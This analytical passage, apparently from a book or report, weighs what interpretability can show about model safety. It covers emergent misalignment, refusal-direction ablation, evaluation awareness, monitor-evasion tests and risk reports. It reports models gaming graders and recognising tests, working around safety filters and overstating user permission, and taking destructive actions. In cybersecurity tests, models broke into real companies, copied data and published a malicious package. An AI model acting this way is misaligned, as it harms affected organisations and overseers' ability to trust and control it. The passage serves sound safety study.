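Even if the auditor could read every part of the hospital's model correctly, a certificate would depend on the reach premise, the assumption that facts about the parts determine how the whole system behaves in use. Many critics doubt this because they think a large model's behaviour is *emergent*. The word has several meanings, and not all of them give a reason to doubt the premise.

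### What emergence means

Machine-learning researchers often call an ability emergent if it appears suddenly as models get bigger. On one test of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object that in science a system shows emergence when its parts become organised in a way that lets a simpler description predict what it does. Engineers can describe flowing water by its mass and pressure, for example, without tracking any molecules.

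Emergence in this sense would help the auditor, who could then ignore most of the weights. But a fluid consists of nearly identical molecules that follow the same simple laws, while training adjusts every weight in a network individually, as Krakauer and colleagues point out. A simpler description of the network may exist, but the auditor can't assume that averaging over the parts will produce it.

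*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines a more worrying sense of emergence. A property of a system is *weakly emergent* if it follows from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but we can derive it only by simulating the system step by step. Some philosophers also believe in *strong* emergence, in which the whole affects its parts in ways that the parts' own properties don't account for, so nobody could derive the resulting behaviour from the parts, even in principle. Bedau finds this idea "uncomfortably like magic" and sees little sign that science needs it.

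A computer produces every output of a neural network by arithmetic on the weights and the input, so strong emergence isn't at issue. Anyone who has the weights and an input can find out what the model does on that input by running it. The auditor needs to know whether there is a quicker way to find out than running the model.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. One pattern of five live cells, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. On an otherwise empty grid, it will therefore be a million cells away after 4 million steps, and nobody has to simulate the journey to know this. Another pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, grows into a sprawling mess. As far as anyone knows, the only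 way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it. (It settles down after 1,103 steps.)

If the dose checker's dangerous errors are like the R pentomino, even an auditor who has all the weights can find them only by testing the model. If they are like the glider, a good explanation could cover prescriptions that nobody has tried. Both patterns follow the same rule, so researchers can't tell which of a system's behaviours are predictable just from knowing that the system is complex. They have to investigate each behaviour separately.

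### Testing the tools on a microprocessor

An auditor who has found an important part of a model may still not know what it does for the whole. Jonas and Kording (2017) studied this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying neuroscientists' methods to a machine that engineers understand completely. The machine was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. They ran three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, on an accurate simulation of the processor's 3,510 transistors.

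Researchers removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three games still started. Removal stopped all three games for 1,560 of the transistors and none for 1,565. The other 385 mattered to only one or two games. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that are not specific to any game, but a researcher might have concluded from these results that some were "Donkey Kong transistors".

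Recordings could mislead too. The activity of a few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. An analysis of all the transistors together found signals that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods revealed that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result, which is what an engineering student learns about it.

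Interpretability researchers use similar methods. Removing a transistor is like switching off an attention head, and finding one that tracks brightness is like training a probe. The measurements of the chip were accurate, but they didn't show what the parts were for or which ones a fourth game would need.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to interpretability. Jonas and Kording studied the chip only while it started up three games, and they think experiments isolating a single operation could have revealed more. Researchers can run such experiments on language models by swapping activations between prompts. The 6502 also shows that people can understand a complex machine from its parts if they know how the parts are organised.

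Even complete knowledge of the chip isn't enough to predict what a console will do, because the same chip ran all three games and only the program differed. A language model's behaviour similarly depends on instructions, documents and tools that people may supply long after the audit.

### More combinations than anyone can test

Parts can also have effects together that none of them has alone. He and colleagues tested all 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations of the 14 attention heads that matter most when GPT-2 Small does the task with the names. They measured each combination on 2,048 pairs of prompts, which gave about 34 million results. When they did the same for five other models with the same architecture, they found that in each of the five, exactly one pair of heads is enough to carry the answer and no single head is. An auditor who tested those heads one by one would have missed the mechanism.

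Every extra head doubles the number of sets of heads. A model with 336 heads has about 10¹⁰¹ sets, and one with 3,000 heads has about 10⁹⁰³. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even faster computers couldn't test every set.

These numbers only rule out checking every combination, though. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, which is also too many to test, but engineers trust it because it repeats one small design 64 times, and they can check that design and how the copies connect. Training doesn't guarantee that a language model has any such structure. To show that no combination of heads causes a fault, the auditor needs a reason to dismiss nearly all of the combinations at once.

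### From the model to the organisation

An audit can examine a neuron, a circuit, a whole model, an agent (a model with tools and memory), a group of agents, or the organisation that runs them. Faults can appear at any of these levels even when everything at the level below works as intended.

Jailbreaks are an example at the level of the whole model. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda described experiments in which a jailbroken model complied with harmful requests even though its activations still showed that it recognised them as harmful. The jailbreak had disrupted the link between recognising harm and refusing. An auditor who examined only the part that recognises harm would have found nothing wrong.

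An agent can make mistakes because of what it stores in memory. Suppose a doctor approves a double dose for one night, and the hospital's agent writes "double dose approved" in its notes. A week later, it reads the note and allows another double dose. The model's weights never changed, and both times it responded reasonably to the text it was given. The error came from the loop between the model and its notes, which exists only once someone connects them.

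A group of agents can fail even if each one passes its own audit. Suppose a prescription goes through three agents, and each may round the dose up by at most 10% to match the tablets in stock. Together they can raise the dose by about 33% without any of them exceeding its limit, because 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.33.

People in an organisation change how they work when a new tool arrives. Suppose the hospital's nurses used to catch 99% of dangerous doses by themselves. The new model catches 95%, and the nurses now rely on it so much that they catch only half of what it misses. The share of dangerous doses that get through rises from 1% to 2.5%, even though the model does exactly what the auditor certified.

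The hospital examples are invented, but similar accidents have happened. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that safety is a property of systems, not of components. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a brief sensor signal as the lander's legs unfolded, which the software treated as touchdown, shutting down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. On that account, no part had broken, but nobody had designed the software to ignore the signal.

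Leveson's approach is to state what the whole system must never do and then enforce these limits at every level, including management. For the hospital, one rule might be that no dose above the usual maximum reaches a patient without a pharmacist's approval. Evidence about the model's circuits could help show how often the model would break this rule, but not whether a pharmacist is on duty at night.

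### Studying the whole first

If the behaviour that matters belongs to the whole system, perhaps researchers should start by studying the whole system. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue for this in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and that few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. They think large networks are complex systems of the same kind, with countless weak connections between a huge number of parts.

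They also argue that a leading model is probably too complex to explain briefly. Its weights fill terabytes, while an explanation people can easily grasp is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is a billion times smaller. If such a short explanation could capture what the model does, the model itself could probably be far simpler. A short explanation therefore has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

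Hendrycks and Hiscott think the field's record supports their view. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that carried out one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts did worse. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer *representation engineering*, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty and strengthen or weaken them. They note that models often behave mostly the same even when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that individual parts matter less than how they are organised.

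The argument about size is weaker than it seems, because the auditor doesn't have to explain everything the model does. A short argument can settle one question about a very large object. For example, anyone can tell whether a trillion-digit number is even by looking at its last digit. But this works because the other digits provably don't affect the answer, and nobody has shown the same for most of a language model's weights.

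Losing unusual cases is a bigger problem for a certificate, but it affects the top-down approach at least as much, because a single pattern for "honesty" leaves out even more detail than a circuit does. Meteorologists can rely on simplified models because they compare their forecasts with the weather every day and know how often they are wrong. An auditor would need a similar record for each pattern, which again requires testing.

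Some researchers see no need to choose between the two approaches. In the forum discussion *SAE vs. RepE*, one writer suggests that both are useful, citing Golden Gate Claude and the circuit for Dallas and Austin. A commenter points out a weakness in the second example. When Anthropic's researchers made the model answer as if Dallas were in China, they multiplied the Texas features by −2. The commenter argues that multiplying them by zero should have been enough if they had cleanly captured the idea of Texas.

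Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This reply is good for a model by itself but weaker for an agent, which isn't closed because it keeps taking in new documents and acting on the world.

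Philosophers also disagree about what follows from the importance of understanding the whole system. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, agree that explaining a system piece by piece doesn't show how it works as a whole, and that safety requires knowing this. But they conclude that researchers should do more mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand.

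Leo Gao points to signs of progress. In 2022 researchers explained how GPT-2 Small does the task with the names, and their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though only in sparse models built for the purpose. In a comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a mathematician asks whether researchers might find a correct explanation for each small region of inputs but no single explanation that covers all inputs. The auditor would then have to know which regions next year's prescriptions will fall into.

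### A few features that changed a whole model

The best evidence that a few parts of a model can control broad behaviour comes from a surprising discovery. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, where "emergent" means little more than "unexpected".

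In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on bad advice about cars, when asked for ways to make money quickly, suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

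To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They asked the model questions known to bring out the bad behaviour and measured how much more active each feature was than before the training. They picked 1,000 features that had become more active, then added each one to the original model's activations to see whether that model would misbehave. They kept the ten with the strongest effect.

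The most powerful of these features, called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made its responses malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. The change in the feature's activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the comparison.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A villain is more likely to give bad code and bad advice, so training on such examples would make the model more likely to imitate a villain. Villains also behave badly in other ways, which would explain why the model misbehaves on unrelated subjects.

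He et al. found similar control over refusals. In five models, removing one pattern from the residual stream cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Adding such a pattern made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. The researchers needed at most 200 live trials per model to certify that removing the pattern stops the model from refusing most harmful requests.

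So a few patterns can control an important behaviour even when the number of possible combinations is enormous. In this respect, these behaviours are more like the glider than the R pentomino. But even 1.4% would be far too high for the hospital.

### What researchers predicted and what they explained afterwards

Nobody predicted emergent misalignment from a model's internals. Betley's team found it by questioning the retrained model, and Wang and colleagues at OpenAI explained it afterwards. Wang's team acknowledge that their audit was relatively easy. They already knew what the bad behaviour was and which questions revealed it, and they could compare the model before and after a short period of training.

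In one test, Wang and colleagues relied less on this knowledge and ranked the features using only the training data. The toxic persona feature and three features for sarcasm still came in the top 100 out of 2.1 million. Someone who read descriptions of the top 100 might have become suspicious without knowing how the model would misbehave. But Wang and colleagues don't know whether such a search could also show which features cause harm.

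The researchers came closer to a prediction when they trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the model still scored zero for misalignment. Mild misalignment appeared in models trained on 25% bad health advice or 75% insecure code. The increase in the feature's activity could be a useful early warning for a developer who doesn't know that some of the training data is bad. But the researchers had chosen the feature using models they knew to be misaligned, and they did not show that the models trained on 5% bad examples would ever do harm. An auditor therefore can't tell how often such a warning would be a false alarm.

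The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. This model scored zero on the main misalignment test too, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive, so in this case the feature pointed to a real problem that the main test had missed.

Research in 2026 came closer to prediction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes finding the relevant patterns before any misaligned model existed and comparing their effects with those of random patterns. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that activations recorded before the harmful training could predict how aligned the model's answers would be afterwards. Such features also affect models other than GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues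 (2026) studied four open models and found that strengthening a single feature could raise an aligned model's misalignment rate to as much as 62%.

Other results are less encouraging. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment depends heavily on superficial details of the training data, and finds only limited evidence of stable internal signs. The apparent recovery of misaligned models after just a few good examples was largely due to a difference in length between the good and bad examples. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) finds that misalignment spreads more from tasks the model had learned well than from tasks it had learned poorly. A developer using these features as a warning would probably have to recheck them for each model and each kind of training.

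The features also don't fully predict which bad behaviours will appear. In OpenAI's experiments, different bad datasets led to different combinations of bad behaviour, none of which matched the effect of any single feature. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with similar overall misalignment rates can behave very differently. This matters to the hospital because a model that insults nurses could have the same rate as one that recommends dangerous doses.

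In 2025, the public version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. Potts calls this "a genuine emergent problem" and notes that people detected it from the model's behaviour. OpenAI fixed it by improving the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, interpretability played no part in predicting or fixing the problem. Potts works on interpretability and defends it, but would rely mainly on large-scale adversarial testing if responsible for judging a model's risks today. Potts would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because behavioural tests will work less well as the stakes rise and models face more determined attacks.

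## How inspection of internals is used in release decisions

Companies must decide whether to release a model before these questions are settled. The system cards they publish with new models mostly describe behavioural tests, but since 2025 Anthropic's cards have also included *white-box* evidence, which comes from a model's weights and activations. Anthropic uses much of this evidence to judge whether it can trust the behavioural tests, a narrower task than finding every fault.

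### Suppressing the signs of a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Sometimes it writes "this looks like a test" in its reasoning, and testers can count how often that happens. But a model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

Anthropic's researchers looked for this unspoken recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company released in September 2025. They found activation patterns that distinguished contrived, test-like scenarios from ordinary ones, suppressed those patterns, and repeated tests for misaligned behaviour. In some tests the model then misbehaved more often, so its good results had probably been due in part to recognising the test. Even with the patterns suppressed, it mostly misbehaved no more than Anthropic's earlier models.

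An experiment like this needs a control. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of 500 tests normally, and in 20 of 500 when researchers suppress the internal patterns it uses to recognise a test. The model may behave better when it recognises a test, but suppression also disturbs its computation, which may itself cause misbehaviour. In Steerling-8B, for instance, changing random concepts altered the answers about as often as changing the relevant ones. Researchers can check for this by suppressing random patterns of the same size instead. If the model then misbehaves in 18 of 500 tests, the disturbance explains nearly all of the increase. A result of no change is also ambiguous, because the model may still recognise the test through patterns the researchers missed.

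In October 2025, Anthropic chose not to report some test results in full in the system card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests were variants of three extreme scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the company's explanation. The model often wrote that it was in a test, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised the tests when it didn't write this. The company therefore did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in real situations.

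### From Mythos Preview to the newest models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, covers a wider range of white-box work. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods, describes a sparse autoencoder that Anthropic trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The autoencoder's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

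To find out which features mattered for a particular output, the researchers used *gradient attribution*. In its usual form, this estimates

effect of a feature ≈ its activation × change in the output per unit of change in the feature

If a feature has an activation of 3, and small increases in that activation raise the output by 0.2 per unit, the feature's estimated effect is 0.6. Estimating effects this way takes far less computation than switching off features one at a time. But it assumes the output would keep changing at the same rate as the activation fell to zero, so it can be wrong about the effect of removing the feature.

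Anthropic also used the features to monitor training. *Section 4b*, a companion summary, describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged some of them using features for deception, distress, evaluation awareness and *reward hacking* (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring). Imperfect features are well suited to this use. A feature that flags many harmless transcripts wastes some of the reviewers' time, but it can still lead them to a problem they would have missed among millions of transcripts.

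As with Sonnet 4.5, the researchers tested what happened when they suppressed the model's unspoken awareness of being evaluated. Yalvaçer suggests in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that the card's most innovative part may be its combination of white-box analysis, measures of evaluation awareness and open discussion of the limits of oversight.

Later cards contain findings that behavioural tests alone could hardly have produced. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" as it took them. Developers couldn't distinguish this from carelessness by observing the actions alone, and the distinction matters because better information might prevent careless actions but probably wouldn't prevent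 those the model already represents as wrong.

Digital Applied (2026), a blog that summarised the card, reports that in coding tasks where the model had a strong opportunity to game the grader, about 24% of training episodes contained signs of awareness of being graded, and about 6% involved active exploitation. The model almost never wrote about this awareness, so testers who read only its reasoning would have missed nearly all of these cases. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, such as how much it hedged, but not the code itself.

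Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The company had seen only modest effects on behaviour but considered the trend worth watching closely. A model that can make this distinction could start to act on it after further training.

White-box evidence makes up a small part of the latest of these cards, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September. It takes up about four of the 49 pages on alignment, compared with 26 of 65 in the card for Sonnet 4.5. Page counts are a crude measure, but the placement of those four pages under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment", alongside a check for sandbagging, is informative.

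The main findings on alignment in that card's summary all come from observing the model's behaviour. For example, Anthropic monitored how its staff used Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. The company found no deliberate underperformance or long-term deception. However, a rate of one in 10,000 would still be a hundred times the hospital's limit, and the figure includes only the cases that the monitoring caught.

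OpenAI similarly wrote of its own tests, in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This is the difference between the first and third statements the hospital's auditor might write. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model was reasoning at length. That figure isn't comparable with the 24% for Anthropic's model, because the tasks and methods differ.

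Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra's internal reasoning is more opaque than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although monitors that use only the model's actions work better on it. As written reasoning becomes less informative, developers have to rely more on actions or on tools that read activations directly.

### Descriptions in sentences

A sparse autoencoder gives the auditor a list of features to interpret. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced a tool that instead describes activations in ordinary sentences. As in any autoencoder, one part compresses the activations and another part rebuilds them. Here, the compressed form is text:

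activations → description → rebuilt activations

The method is *unsupervised*, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions for training. A description is good if the activations can be rebuilt accurately from it. For example, when the hospital's model reads a made-up prescription, the tool might output "a dosing question with an invented patient, probably a test".

*Anthropic NLAs* (Karanjkar, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used NLAs in pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It also reports that on 26% of problems from SWE-bench, a standard set of programming tasks, the NLA descriptions showed Claude recognising that it was being tested, although Claude never said so.

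The tool can *confabulate*, inventing details that aren't in the activations, and a fluent description makes them easy to believe. Training only partly prevents this. For example, falsely adding "probably a test" to a description doesn't lower the score if the part that rebuilds the activations ignores those words. The part that writes the description and the part that rebuilds the activations could also come to use a phrase as a code for something other than its ordinary meaning.

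Confabulation makes the percentages hard to interpret. Let *t* be the true share of cases in which the model recognises a test, *d* the share of those cases that the tool detects, and *c* the share of other cases in which it invents a sign of recognition. Then

measured share = d · t + c · (1 − t)

If the measured share is 26% and the tool detects 80% of true cases, the true share depends on the tool's false positive rate. It is 28% if the tool wrongly flags 5% of the other cases, but 10% if it wrongly flags 20% of them.

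Comparing tests with ordinary use would help, because if a tool's descriptions include "this is a test" just as often during ordinary use, the phrase is probably spurious. An auditor could also delete a phrase from a description and check whether the activations rebuilt from it become less accurate. If accuracy doesn't change, the phrase did not help rebuild the activations. Even if accuracy falls, the auditor still has to show that the phrase means what it appears to mean, for example with an intervention.

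### The case that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines the company's evidence into an argument about catastrophic harm. It covers Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic distinguishes misalignment it knows about from misalignment it doesn't, and *pervasive* misalignment, which affects behaviour across a wide range of inputs, from *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears only in some situations. The expected harm from each kind is roughly

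chance that it exists × harm if nothing stops it × chance that nothing stops it

Anthropic makes no detailed argument about the second factor for unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment. On the third, it says only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. The case therefore depends mostly on the first factor, which is the subject of Claim 3, "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim.

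| Evidence | Reasoning | How likely such misalignment is |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Anthropic models | They had similar training, and nobody found such misalignment in them | Unlikely |
| Deliberately harmful training | Experiments can produce such misalignment, but it is easy to notice and unlikely to arise by accident | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training of these models | Such behaviour would probably have appeared during training | Somewhat unlikely |
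| The alignment assessment | It had many chances to find such misalignment | Unlikely |

None of the first three arguments needs an explanation of what happens inside the model. Interpretability is mainly relevant to the fourth, where it can help to show that evaluation awareness didn't distort the tests. It is one of several sources of evidence for that claim, which would be weaker without it but would still hold.

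Each of the four arguments supports "unlikely", but because they overlap, together they support "very unlikely" less strongly than four independent arguments would. The first assumes that Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment in earlier models, and the fourth assumes that Anthropic would notice it now. Both depend on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, Anthropic's term for the ability to undermine oversight on purpose.

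Even a small chance that a misaligned model can hide its misalignment makes a clean record weaker evidence. Suppose the chance of severe hidden misalignment is 5% before anyone looks at the evidence, and a misaligned model that can't hide has a 1% chance of producing a record as clean as the real one. If hiding is impossible, the clean record lowers the chance of misalignment to about 0.05%. If there is a 2% chance that a misaligned model could hide perfectly, the same record lowers it only to about 0.16%. Making the tests a hundred times more sensitive to models that can't hide would lower it only a little further, to about 0.11%. To lower it much more, the auditor needs evidence about whether the model can hide.

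So far, Anthropic has measured how hard its models are to monitor partly through behaviour. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing. *Section 4b* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded about 4–5% of the time when the monitor had realistic access, and 13.8% of the time when the model could reason in private. Mythos Preview and its successors did well by the standards of their time. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert tasks and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which it takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

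Written reasoning may also have become less trustworthy because of how Anthropic trained its models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz highlights the August report's discussion of training that exposed the models' reasoning to pressure from graders. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good instead of revealing what the model is doing. A tool that reads activations could help, provided developers don't train the model against that tool too.

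Anthropic acknowledges several of these weaknesses. It says that models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.

### How the argument has changed since 2025

Anthropic first tried this kind of argument in a pilot about Claude Opus 4. The company had already released the model, so the pilot was practice for later decisions. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of sabotage by the model contributing significantly to a later catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible.

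Anthropic was moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. The company didn't consider these two general points sufficient, so it also analysed the most likely routes to sabotage one at a time. It said it was describing the existing risk, not arguing that the risk met a limit set in advance.

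Anthropic's next general report, in February 2026, had about a page on interpretability. It appeared under the heading "Exploratory interpretability investigations", next to experiments with deliberately misaligned models and tests of whether written reasoning was faithful. Anthropic next claimed that the models had limited ability to reason without writing their reasoning down.

In April, Anthropic judged the risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, but higher than for earlier models. It had found errors in its own processes, which it said reflected a standard of rigour that "would be insufficient for more capable future models". Yet according to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Anthropic concluded that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", mainly because its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model.

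That is close to the completeness premise, and evidence about how often an assessment catches planted faults can't fully support it. By August the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, rather than anything found by inspecting the models' internals.

### What METR accepted and what it did not

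METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. In 2025, METR and an internal Anthropic team both saw more evidence than the public did. Bowman and colleagues report that both agreed with the estimated level of risk but had doubts about some of the evidence and arguments. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR again found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

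The review of the August report's misalignment argument is more critical. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

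If a model is safe because it can't carry out a complicated plan, a more capable successor loses that protection even if its training is just as good. Evidence that a model has no dangerous goals would be more durable, and interpretability is supposed to supply it. Jurkovic and colleagues' judgement implies that this evidence was not yet strong enough to be the basis of the safety argument.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". They did not examine the models or the underlying data, so they couldn't check whether a feature's label was accurate or a suppression experiment had a good control. Anthropic could also veto publication, although it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

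METR had much more access for a second review, of the risk that AI speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody outside Anthropic has published a comparably deep check of the misalignment argument.

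### Whether inspection has changed a release

There seems to be no public case of a developer blocking or delaying a release because of what researchers found inside a model. The clearest opportunity to do so came with Mythos 5. Anthropic had white-box evidence that the model represented some of its own destructive actions as wrong while taking them, and it published that finding in the card released with the model. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) later named a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task as one cause of the summer's incidents, and noted that earlier cards had already described it.

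Companies have also restricted or held back models for reasons other than what inspection of their internals found. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards. Only vetted users can get it, because of what people might do with it in biology and cybersecurity. Amodei lists the delay of Mythos among several safety measures that cost Anthropic money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced the company to act in several of the listed cases. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, but this doesn't show that inspection found a problem with it.

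Inspection of internals has had more effect before and after the release decision than on the decision itself. During training, it helps researchers find transcripts they should read. After the decision, it changes how much they trust a good test result and what they tell the public about it. These are improvements, but a company can make all of them without changing its planned release date.

Visible failures have had a stronger effect. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after these failures. Cotra also argues that companies rarely make structured, standard safety claims that an outsider could clearly verify or refute. She adds that nobody can easily tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment tests.

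A developer could give white-box evidence more weight by stating in advance which result would stop a release. For example, it could promise to hold back any model that misbehaves more than twice as often when researchers suppress its internal signs of being tested as when they suppress random internal patterns. An outside auditor with access to the model could then repeat the experiment and check whether the developer had kept its promise.

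## Failures that pre-release audits did not foresee

A promise to hold back a faulty model only helps with faults that show up in the developer's tests. In 2026 several Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during tests of their hacking skills, and Anthropic's audits had not suggested that they would go this far. The company then examined the models with nearly every method it had, including interpretability, and published what each method showed.

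### Four incidents in misconfigured tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three, and Anthropic found a fourth in August.

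In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did |
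|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | Entered another organisation's machine and read one person's personal information |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional one | Attacked the real company, copied user data and, in one run, deleted an account |
| Mythos 5 | The exercise mentioned a software package that didn't exist on the real public registry | Published a malicious package under that name, then used credentials leaked by one of the 15 outside systems that installed it |
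| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically partway through | Looked for a replacement, broke into an unrelated company's system, then recognised it as real and stopped |

These runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The models ran without the filters that normally block hacking, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic found no sign that any model tried to hide what it had done or pursued a goal beyond the exercise. The company later screened about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

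### How the diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). The models had been told they had no internet access, so it seemed arguably reasonable for them to treat everything they reached as part of the simulation. Anthropic was also cautiously optimistic because the research model, the newest of the three then known, had stopped on its own.

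By the end of August, Anthropic also blamed the models. It suspected that training on tasks that rewarded cheating had contributed. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that it could cheat on. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems more severely than any of the company's released models. This shows that such training can cause the behaviour, but not that it caused these incidents.

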